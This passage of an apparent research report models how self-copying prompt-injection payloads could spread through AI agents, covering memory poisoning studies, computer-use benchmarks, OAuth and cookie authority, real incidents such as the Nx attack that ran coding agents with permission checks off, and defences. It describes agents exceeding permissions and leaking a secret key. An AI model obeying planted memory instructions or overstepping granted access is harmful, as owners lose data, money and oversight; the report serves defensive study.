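Cached input has become much cheaper within a few months. Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and $0.25 for its successor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI cut its price from $1 for GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which gives developers a reason to compact the context long before the window is full.

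If companies follow the pattern of the past two and a half years, the main commercial models will still have windows of one or two million tokens at the end of 2028. If windows instead double every year, they will reach about four million tokens, and a payload of 12,500 tokens will fill 0.3 percent of one. If the price of cached input also halves every year, from $0.20 to $0.05 per million tokens, rereading a full four-million-token window will cost 20 cents, the same as rereading one million tokens now. If the price doesn't change, each step that rereads the full window will cost 80 cents, and most owners will probably prefer summaries and searchable notes.

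The lower figure looks more likely, because search already gives agents more text than a window can hold, at a fraction of the cost. In either case, the extra room would do little to help a parasitic AI copy itself. It would gain more from hosts that reason better over the million tokens they already have, especially if weaker models reach the 96 percent that Gemini 4 Carbon scores on GraphWalks.

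## Persistent memory: surviving the end of a session

Ending a session empties the context window, whatever its size. Before 2024, this removed a payload from most chat assistants even if nobody had noticed it. Persistent memory, which reached the main assistants in about a year and a half, weakened that protection.

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on past conversations. Gemini began saving facts for paying users in November 2024 and drawing on their past chats in February 2025, and Anthropic brought memory to Claude for workplace teams in September 2025. Programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instead read plain-text instruction files from the user's folders. Personal agents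 that are always on and keep their files between sessions followed in 2026, including SpaceXAI's Grok Bot in August and Meta's Muse in September.

Assistants can now also remember things that nobody typed into a chat. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* describes an optional feature that turns a user's Mac activity into plain-text memory files. The user chooses which apps and websites contribute, and can pause the feature, open the files or clear the history.

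### How stored text returns to the model

A saved fact is a short note, such as the user's job or preferred writing style, that the harness adds to later conversations. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model writes the note by calling a memory tool. Other systems use a separate program that reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to store. Either way, a document or web page can influence what gets saved, because the model or program reads it along with the user's words. ChatGPT puts all its saved facts into every conversation. Users can usually see the list in the settings, and in Microsoft 365 Copilot they can also delete individual memories or turn the feature off.

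With search over past conversations, the harness keeps old chats, or notes taken from them, and retrieves what seems relevant to a new request. Morris II's email assistant searched its mailbox in much the same way. The store may contain text from anyone whose writing entered an earlier chat. The owner can delete a conversation, but first has to work out which one caused the problem. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues found in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) that when a model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked a planted one for 90 to 98 percent of requests on a related subject, but for only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated requests.

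The harness loads a startup file before the owner types anything, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. Both the owner and the agent can write to the file. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people also copy files that strangers have published. The file may point to further notes, which enter the context window only if the agent opens them. The owner can read the file and the notes in a text editor, compare them with earlier versions and delete lines.

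The reproduction number, R, depends on which of these mechanisms preserves the payload. In the earlier example, a host contacts 4 agents a day and infects 5 percent of them, or 0.2 new hosts a day. If the payload disappears after an eight-hour session, R is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. If it stays in a startup file for 30 days before the owner notices, R is 6. If it stays in a searchable store for the same 30 days but the agent retrieves it in only 15 percent of sessions, R is about 0.9, and the infection slowly dies out.

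### Getting into memory

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that a web page could write to ChatGPT's memory. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack. When a user of the ChatGPT app for Mac opened a hostile page, the model saved an instruction from the page as a memory. Every new conversation then contained the instruction, and the app sent whatever the user typed, along with ChatGPT's replies, to Rehberger's server. This would have continued until the user found and deleted the memory or OpenAI blocked the leak. Rehberger published a working demonstration but no success rate. One version stopped working in July 2024, and Rehberger found a way around the change.

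OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report about false memories in May 2024 as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In September it fixed the flaw that let the data leave the app. But web pages could still write to memory, and Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly.

Documents could still plant false memories in 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairings of an ordinary document with a false memory to hide in it. When the model controlled the memory tool, the documents planted false preferences and beliefs in 99.8 percent of trials with GPT-5.5, 95 percent with Kimi K2.6 and 64 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files, the rate was 91.5 percent with GPT-5.5 and 6.5 percent with Claude.

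They then tried some attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 out of 25 worked on each. This shows that the results carry over to real products, but it doesn't give the success rate of a typical attempt, because they had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in simulation.

A planted memory must also be recalled and change what the model does. The attacks completed all of these steps for 41 to 74 percent of related requests when they aimed to change the assistant's answers, and for 3 to 66 percent when they aimed to change an agent's actions. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5 percent.

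If an agent's users share one memory, an attacker can also plant records just by asking questions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this attack, which they called MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. They got agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o to store misleading examples of their own reasoning, which the agents later followed when answering other users. For instance, a medical agent looked up one patient's data when a user asked about another. The attack planted its records in 98.2 percent of attempts and misled the agents on 76.8 percent of later requests.

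MINJA is weaker evidence about personal assistants, since a stranger normally can't question them. But it shows that harmless memories can dilute harmful ones. As the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69 to 31 percent on one set of hospital records, though it stayed above 80 percent in two other tests.

### Staying there

Yang and colleagues tested a self-renewing payload, which they call a Zombie Agent attack. It lasted through about 20 unrelated tasks in a sliding window because it kept sending the agent back to the hostile web page, so taking the page down would probably have ended the infection.

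They also tested agents that search a database of 3,000 memories. After 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to the hostile page, the database held about 240 copies of the payload, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 memories for an unrelated task, about 23 were hostile. This suggests that a payload can overcome selective search by storing many copies of itself, though few real agents would be exposed to it 300 times.

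Text planted in startup files, or in the notes they point to, often stays there even when the model recognizes it. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite such files by showing them hostile text from outside, so they planted the text themselves. They then ran three sessions in a row, two of them with tasks that could trigger it. Claude Opus 4.7 acted on the planted text in 27 percent of those tasks but left it in place in 97 percent of the sequences. In some cases it identified the text as an attack, ignored it and asked the owner whether to delete it. If the owner doesn't answer, a weaker model may read the text in a later session and obey it.

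Other models were more willing to edit. With GPT-5.2, Codex removed an instruction to expose a private key in all ten trials. But it failed to recognize an instruction to install an outdated, insecure program as harmful, and in one case moved that instruction into the startup file, where it would load every session. Each combination of model and attack had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

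A broader test, *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found similar results across 310 cases, each run on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The harmful content persisted in 84.2 percent of cases, and in 50.3 percent the agent later recalled it and caused the intended harm.

### From one memory to the next

*Share-Borne AI Virus* uses shared documents to link such memories into a chain, in assistants with OpenClaw's default memory file. In 36 small groups, one infected document spread its aim to the memories of 38 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 percent with Kimi K2.6 and 85 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. The models differed even more over long chains. With Luna, the number of surviving chains halved about every two hops, while with DeepSeek-V4-Pro each hop had an estimated 98 percent chance of leading to another.

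The small groups ran for 10 to 20 time steps and the large ones for up to 60. In the large groups, a chain could stall for more than 20 steps and then resume when someone's assistant read an old document.

In these chains, infected assistants sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the payload and returned it. In a test without the server, the payload and its instructions to spread reached only 21 percent of assistants, and 30 percent of runs got as far as a second hop. That test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a modest search for a good payload, so the server may not account for the whole difference. Blocking connections to unknown servers would still have stopped the attack that relied on the server.

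The attack was also expensive to develop for some models. Finding a payload that worked on Luna took 4,002 test jobs, compared with 109 for the easiest model. The researchers stopped their search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Outside the laboratory, businesses have tried to use assistants' memories for advertising. They hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, both for a summary and for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding these buttons to a website were freely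 available.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some attacks that had worked on Copilot no longer did. These prompts didn't copy themselves, so they were not parasitic AI. But they show that ordinary companies have a commercial reason to put text in other people's assistants, and an owner has little reason to delete a memory that looks like a mild preference.

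### Goals, records and delay

Memory lets a payload's aim outlast the task that brought the payload in. With a startup file, a host could work on that aim every day, which raises the ceiling on what a parasitic AI can do through each host.

Memory can also hold a record of what worked. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 added code that exposed a private key in 60 percent of first sessions and 100 percent of later ones. The researchers attribute the increase to code from the first session that was still in the project and made the instruction look like normal practice. Nobody had designed the payload to exploit this, and none of these studies tested a payload that has its hosts record which attempts succeeded.

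Stored instructions can cause harm long after an agent reads them. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier's document with payment instructions that are valid until June 30. An assistant reads it in May and stores the instructions without the expiry date, then sends a payment to the wrong account on July 13. By then the owner may have forgotten the document. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that checks made when a record is written miss records that become harmful only in combination with others, or only when a particular request arrives. A plan could therefore be spread across several notes that each look harmless.

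### Reading, comparing and wiping

A payload in memory is text, so people and programs can look for it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checks, before each write to memory, whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. OpenClaw did not run this kind of check by default.

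False facts are harder to catch than instructions. The filter in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) caught 83 percent of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5 percent of harmless text, but it let through all 360 false memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that agents store such entries because they look like valid facts, policies or past experience. A parasitic AI is harder to disguise this way, because its payload must include some instruction to spread.

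However, once the agent has summarized the instruction, the text may no longer look like it came from an outside source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and proposes tying a memory's authority to its original source, so that rewriting the memory can't give it more authority.

Developers can also warn the model not to form memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues compared two versions of this defence. One used a warning that a program had refined through repeated tests. The other combined a simpler warning with markers around outside text. They also adapted the attack to each defence. The table shows the percentage of trials in which they planted a false preference or belief.

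| Model | No defence | Refined warning | Refined warning, adapted attack | Simple warning and markers | Simple warning and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

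Claude and Gemini were almost immune with either defence, but with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the simple warning and markers still let through 68 percent of the original attacks. Three other prompt defences did little against the Zombie Agent attack, which still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Detection can also be uneven. A prompt that Dong and colleagues wrote for the medical agent caught at least 96 percent of malicious queries on that agent but none on two others. A more general prompt caught some on every agent but flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in one test.

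Memory defences seem to need little extra computation. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations with no attack. Together they used 4.5 percent more tokens, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. One defence, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory on 15 percent of questions. A reviewer found no good reason for 48 of 50 such decisions.

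Some memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it, so that developers can reconstruct what the agent knew at a given time. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems with a cancelled policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the cancelled one first, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. An owner who marks a payload as invalid in such a system may not have disabled it.

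Agents are also unreliable at cleaning their own memory. In *MemSecBench*, agents removed the harmful content and kept all the useful memories in only 56.1 percent of infected cases. The owner can instead wipe the whole memory, but this erases everything the agent has learned, and documents the agent wrote earlier can infect it again.

### If agents learn by changing their weights

A wipe works because the text is the only thing the agent has kept. Yang and colleagues describe an agent's state as its weights, θ, and its memory, M. In the agents they study, a session with text C changes only the memory:

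M′ = F(M, C) and θ′ = θ

If the owner restores the old M, the agent is back where it started. An agent that learned by updating its weights would also change θ:

θ′ = θ + Δ(C)

Here Δ(C) is the change that training on the session makes to the agent's weights. Deleting the memory file wouldn't undo that change. The owner couldn't find it by reading the weights, which are only numbers. They would have to test the agent's behaviour, or restore an older copy of the weights and lose what the agent had learned since.

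The memory features described above all store text. In deployed products, the provider makes most weight updates, by training new models partly on users' conversations and releasing them every few months. Some companies do this faster. In September 2025, the maker of the programming tool Cursor said it was retraining its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted and releasing new versions several times a day. All users get the same new weights, so this differs from a personal agent that learns from its own owner's work.

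A shared update could spread a harmful habit to every user at once, but the provider can test the update before release and reverse it for everyone. Learning in a single agent would be harder to supervise. The risk would be smaller if the agent kept what it learned in an adapter, a small separate set of weights added to the main model. The owner could delete the adapter like any other file, but couldn't read it to see what the agent had learned.

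Changed weights also wouldn't spread by themselves. To infect an agent with different weights, a host would still have to write out the payload as text. But there is a risk that the host might write it out again even after its owner had wiped every file.

Memory products spread quickly between 2024 and 2026, but there is no clear sign that newer models are harder to infect without added defences. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false preferences in undefended GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 almost equally often. What happens by the end of 2028 therefore depends heavily on how often someone checks the memory. If providers scan every memory weekly and always find the payload, it lasts 3.5 days on average, and R in the earlier example is 0.7. If each scan finds the payload only half the time, it lasts 10.5 days on average and R is 2.1. If agents learn through their weights and owners restore a clean copy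 every 90 days, the influence lasts 45 days on average. R could then reach 9, provided the host kept reproducing the payload at the same rate.

Text will probably remain the main form of agent memory until then, because it takes little storage, owners can correct it, and it still works when the provider replaces the model. Changes to one model's weights generally don't carry over to its successor.

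## Computer use and delegated accounts: what a host can reach

A payload that stays in an agent's memory can do only what the agent's reach and authority allow. Reach is the set of programs and websites the agent can operate, and authority is what it has permission to do there. An agent that can use any website but has no logins has wide reach and almost no authority, while one that can only approve invoices in a company's accounts has narrow reach and a lot of authority.

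Reach is easier to measure than authority because researchers regularly test how well models use a computer. Authority depends on what owners and employers agree to, and much of the evidence about it comes from surveys.

### How a model uses a screen

Until late 2024, an agent could usually operate a service only if a developer had written code to connect the two. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could use ordinary software through the screen. The harness repeats four steps:

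1. It takes a screenshot and passes it to the model.
2. The model works out what is on the screen and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type.
3. The harness carries out the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard.
4. The screen changes, and the harness takes another screenshot.

To click in the right place, the model has to give the distance in pixels from the edges of the screen. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. The company trained it on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the skill carried over to other software. Claude was slow and made many mistakes. It couldn't drag or zoom, and it missed notifications that appeared and disappeared between screenshots. During one demonstration it accidentally stopped the screen recording, and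 Anthropic lost the footage.

### From 15 to 86 percent

The usual test of this skill is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks on a real operating system, with scripts that check the result. Claude completed 14.9 percent of the tasks at its release, and the next-best model of its kind completed 7.7 percent. Anthropic reported that Claude reached 22.0 percent when allowed more steps.

The later scores below come from Greverse, VentureBeat, Future Humanism (2026), *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. *OSWorld 2.0* introduced a harder successor to the test, and Yutori's leaderboard is a copy of the official results.

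| Date | Model | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | Greverse |
| October 2025 | Best result at the time | 61.4% | VentureBeat |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | Greverse |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Future Humanism |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
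| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |
| Human baseline | People | 72.4% | Future Humanism |

Scores from late 2025 onward come from a corrected version of the test, so they are only roughly comparable to earlier ones. But in less than two years, models went from scoring about a fifth as high as humans to scoring well above them.

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do a morning's office work. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. To file an expenses claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts to bank records, take account of an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. Two people worked through each task to check that it was possible, but this doesn't give a human success rate to compare with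 the 72.4 percent on the older test.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of these tasks in full. Its partial score, which gives credit for each part of a task done correctly, was 54.8 percent. On December 5, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.3 percent completed and a partial score of 77.7 percent. Another entry there for Opus 5 at the same effort setting has only 31.4 percent completed, so some of the gain since June may come from differences between runs or versions of the test.

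Companies' own figures are in a similar range. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that need no internet access, at about 40 minutes per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 percent, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, according to Steel.dev. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed 47.5 and 46.9 percent of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in which about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

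The relevant benchmark score depends on what the payload tells the host to do. Sending an email or opening a file resembles the tasks in OSWorld, where the best general model fails about one in seven. A plan that runs through several systems is closer to *OSWorld 2.0*, where the leading model leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished. But an attacker may not need the agent to finish the task, for example if it copies a customer list and then fails to format it.

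### Why an agent no longer needs a connection to each service

Anthropic said in 2024 that it aimed to make the model fit the tools, whereas developers had previously made tools to fit the model. An agent that can use a service's existing buttons, menus and forms needs no special code from the service's developer. It can therefore use old software that offers no other means of access, such as the outdated reimbursement website in the expenses task. When GPT-6 Astra came out, TechRadar noted that businesses wouldn't necessarily need purpose-built connections to automate parts of their work.

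Cheaper models can now use computers too. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that Google previously offered computer use in a separate Gemini 2.5 model but has since built it into Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small, fast model. It also reports that Flash scored 78.4 percent on OSWorld. A parasitic AI can therefore control a mouse and keyboard even if its host doesn't run a leading model.

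Operating a computer through the screen is still expensive. In the June tests, an average *OSWorld 2.0* task cost about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $25 with GPT-5.5. Many websites also try to block automated visitors, which is one reason *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of email, banking and chat services. Owners who want an agent to read their mail every ten minutes will probably keep using a direct connection where one exists.

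### Tokens, scopes and browser sessions

To get an agent past a login page, the owner can connect an account or leave a browser logged in.

Connecting an account usually works through a system called OAuth, which spares the owner from handing over a password:

1. The owner asks to connect the agent to a service, such as a calendar.
2. The service lists what the agent wants to do, and the owner agrees.
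3. The service gives the harness an access token, a string of characters that it will accept in place of a password. It often adds a refresh token.
4. The harness attaches the access token to every request. When the token expires, commonly after about an hour, the harness uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the owner again.

Each item on the service's list is a scope, which permits a kind of action. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent may read data and run analyses, another agent may also change and export data, and only a human administrator may change the settings. Scopes are usually coarse. Permission to send email, for instance, normally covers strangers as well as colleagues.

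The owner or the service can revoke access by cancelling the refresh token, but an access token the harness already holds may keep working until it expires.

A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and a service, including the code and the login. Since November 2024, many connectors have followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for how agents find and use tools. Connecting ten kinds of agent to a hundred services could take up to 1,000 separate links without a standard, but takes only 110 implementations with one, because each agent and each service has to support it only once. There are now tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026).

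*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization regardless of who is calling. One agent could then act with permission that someone gave to another agent.

When a person logs in to a website, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser and treats every request that carries it as coming from that person. A cookie has no list of scopes, so an agent working in that browser can do whatever its owner could do there, unless the site asks for the password again before a sensitive step. Computer use tends to widen an agent's authority along with its reach, because owners who let an agent use their browser seldom limit what it may do there.

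Requests from a hijacked agent look the same to the service as requests from an obedient one, because both come from the usual agent with a valid token or cookie. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its authority for them. A parasitic AI doesn't have to steal a password because its host already has access to the account and will use it on the parasite's behalf.

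### One hijacked assistant with four sets of accounts

Suppose Nadia, who runs a small design firm, has an assistant that picks up a payload from the text of a meeting invitation. At first the assistant's only tool is read-only access to her calendar. The host can read her appointments and give her wrong answers about them, but it can't write to anyone or contact other agents, so the payload's reproduction number is zero.

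Nadia then connects her email and lets the assistant send messages. As in the earlier example, the host now contacts four new agents a day, infects 5 percent of them and keeps the payload for ten days, so R is 2. Access to her mailbox may also let the assistant get into accounts she hasn't connected and never meant to share, because many websites let a user reset a password through an emailed link.

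The host next gets access to cloud storage, with permission to read and edit files. If three more agents a day open a document that the host has edited, R rises to 7 × 0.05 × 10 = 3.5. The host can now also find contracts and bank statements and email them to someone, which neither tool would allow alone. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that whoever manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools.

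Finally, Nadia adds a payment card with a limit of $2,000 a day. The card brings the host no new contacts, but the host could spend $20,000 over ten days. The card might also expose the infection. If Nadia notices an odd charge and cleans up after two days, R falls to 7 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.7.

| What the assistant can use | New agents contacted per day | R | Worst result for Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, read-only | 0 | 0 | Wrong information about her own appointments |
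| Email as well | 4 | 2 | Messages in her name and possibly lost accounts |
| Cloud storage as well | 7 | 3.5 | Private files sent to strangers |
| Payment card as well | 7 | 3.5, or 0.7 if she notices on day two | $20,000, or $4,000 if she notices on day two |

Every row has the same model, payload and owner. Access to email and storage spreads the payload most, and access to the card adds most to the cost of a single infection.

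### How much authority owners give

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). Agents were already automating tasks at 67 percent of the organizations. Forty-three percent used shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31 percent said agents sometimes worked under a person's own identity (Security Point Break, *AI Agent Overload*, 2026). An agent that works under a person's identity gets all of that person's permissions. Nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

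The same survey found that 68 percent of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. This probably helps a parasitic AI as much as the excess access does. An investigator who sees a strange email in the records has to work out whether an employee or an agent sent it, and the payload remains active in the meantime.

These figures need some caution because Aembit, which sells software for managing such access, commissioned the survey, and agreeing that agents "often" have too much access is an opinion. Answers also varied between two other Alliance surveys, both published in April 2026. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47 percent of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53 percent of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions.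 The Alliance announced that in the other survey, 65 percent reported an incident and 82 percent had agents running that they hadn't known about. Some of those agents kept their credentials long after anyone needed them.

*SkillScope* (2026) used automated scans to examine skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent a new ability. Its counts by category imply that about 6,600 skills took actions beyond what their task required. These actions came mainly from the written instructions, so a scan of the code alone would miss many of them.

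Users and software also had more authority than they needed before AI agents existed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis in which users and programs in company cloud systems used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, 99.8 percent of which had more authority than they needed. Agents seem to add to the problem through the tools they choose. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30 percent of the time when a more limited one would have worked.

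An agent with broad access can do damage even if nobody has hijacked it. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site and published a secret key that was in one of the files.

### Stolen tokens and borrowed coding agents

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales websites, owned by Salesloft. Its customers connected it to other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 attackers obtained the access and refresh tokens behind those connections. From August 8 to at least August 18 they exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. Wiz noted that on August 9 the attackers also used stolen tokens to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.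 Google, Salesforce and Salesloft then revoked the tokens.

The attackers used the chat agent's tokens directly, so they did not need to manipulate the agent. The case shows how far an attack can spread through one supplier's store of delegated credentials.

The Nx attack began on August 26, 2025, when attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. These versions searched developers' computers for passwords and tokens. If a coding agent such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q was installed, they also started it with its permission checks turned off and prompted it to look for files worth stealing. The altered versions were available for about five hours. The attackers collected more than a thousand working GitHub tokens and later used some of them to make thousands of private code repositories public.

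A year later, attackers used the coding agent Cursor against seven companies by presenting a break-in to it as a simulation, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

None of these attacks involved parasitic AI, since no text passed from one agent to the next. Nx came closest because it used its victims' own agents, but they only helped with the search, and ordinary malware spread the attack.

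### Giving agents less authority

Short-lived tokens are the standard defense against token theft. A thief who steals an access token that expires in an hour can use it for only that hour, but a thief who also has the refresh token can continue until someone revokes it. Expiry protects much less against a parasitic AI, because the host never takes the token out of the harness, which renews it as usual. To limit a host, the owner's consent would have to expire too, so that Nadia had to reapprove the connection every week or for each new task.

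An agent with a separate identity has its own account, with only the permissions it needs. Its actions appear under its own name, and the owner can shut it off without locking out an employee. This would shorten the time before an infected agent is removed, and so lower R, even if the agent were just as easy to infect.

Requiring approval lets a person stop an agent before it takes a consequential action. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) says that ChatGPT's agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent stops working if the user switches to another tab. In OpenAI's browser, Atlas, users can also start the agent in a logged-out mode, which lets it browse the web without access to their accounts. Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm financial transactions, but developers decide whether to build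 that in.

Having to approve every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps on an *OSWorld 2.0* task. At five seconds per approval, its owner would spend about 26 minutes approving steps for work that takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. Owners therefore tend to grant broad permission in advance.

OpenAI's Auto-review feature automates part of the checking of an agent's actions and can refuse them. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0 percent without Auto-review and 4.3 percent with it. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 2.4 and 1.8 percent, so most of the newer model's improvement did not depend on Auto-review. The test covers misbehaviour in general and provides little evidence about a payload written to deceive both the agent and the reviewer.

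The most ambitious measures are designed to limit the harm when manipulation works, as it sometimes will. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can pay out. In agents, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source (a way for an outsider to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that becomes dangerous under that influence). When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a check called Safe Url either shows the user what would be sent or blocks it.

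This protects private data better than it prevents copying. A host that adds the payload to a normal reply to a colleague sends no secrets and contacts nobody unusual, so a check designed to stop leaks may not flag the message.

### How many organizations use these measures

Giving agents separate identities is the best-documented measure. More than half of the organizations in the January survey gave agents workload identities, which belong to a program instead of a person. Many of the same organizations also used shared accounts or employees' identities for agents, so the share that has switched completely must be smaller.

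Token lifetimes are harder to measure. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), another survey of companies, found widespread reliance on static credentials, such as keys that stay valid until someone replaces them. Strata, the security company that commissioned the survey, has reported that 40 percent of organizations are increasing their identity and security budgets because of agents, and that 34 percent have a separate budget for governing them. These budgets suggest intent, but they don't show that any agent has had a permission removed.

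The requirement that users approve an agent's purchases reached many people quickly because OpenAI built it into a consumer product. There is no comparable figure for how many people it reaches through agents that companies build themselves, where each developer decides whether to require approval.

### Two trends to the end of 2028

In December 2026 the best agents do short computer tasks more reliably than people and complete a little under half of the long ones. OSWorld scores took 22 months to rise from 14.9 to 86 percent. If *OSWorld 2.0* follows the same course from its 20.6 percent in June 2026, the best agents will complete about 86 percent of its tasks by the spring of 2028. Leaderboard scores are currently ahead of that pace. At that pace, a host would be able to use most office software for an hour or two without a special connection by the end of 2028, and cheap models would probably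 be able to do the same soon after.

There is no comparable record of scores for controls on authority. The number of agents on shared accounts could rise even as the practice becomes less common. Suppose that 43 percent of agents run on shared accounts today, borrowing the survey's figure for organizations, and that this share falls by a quarter each year while the total number of agents doubles. After three years, about 18 percent of agents would run on shared accounts, but there would be eight times as many agents, so the number on shared accounts would have more than tripled, from 43 to about 145 for every 100 agents that exist today.

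Reach is therefore growing faster than the controls on authority, and the gap will probably still be there in 2028. A new model extends the reach of every agent that uses it as soon as it is released. To cut back permissions, a company has to find its agents, work out what each one needs and risk breaking something. Consumer products could move faster, since one update can change the default permissions for millions of accounts.

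The controls will probably also be uneven. Payments and leaks of private data cost someone money, and providers already put checks on both, but few owners will want to approve every email or edit to a shared document. If the checks develop along those lines, they will limit what a parasitic AI can do through each host more than how many hosts it can have.

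## Background agents: how long and how well a host works alone

An agent with broad permissions is more useful to a parasitic AI when nobody is watching it. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant on Friday evening to rebuild her firm's website, a job that would take a skilled developer eight hours. The assistant finishes in two hours, but Nadia doesn't look at the result until Monday morning, 60 hours after she asked.

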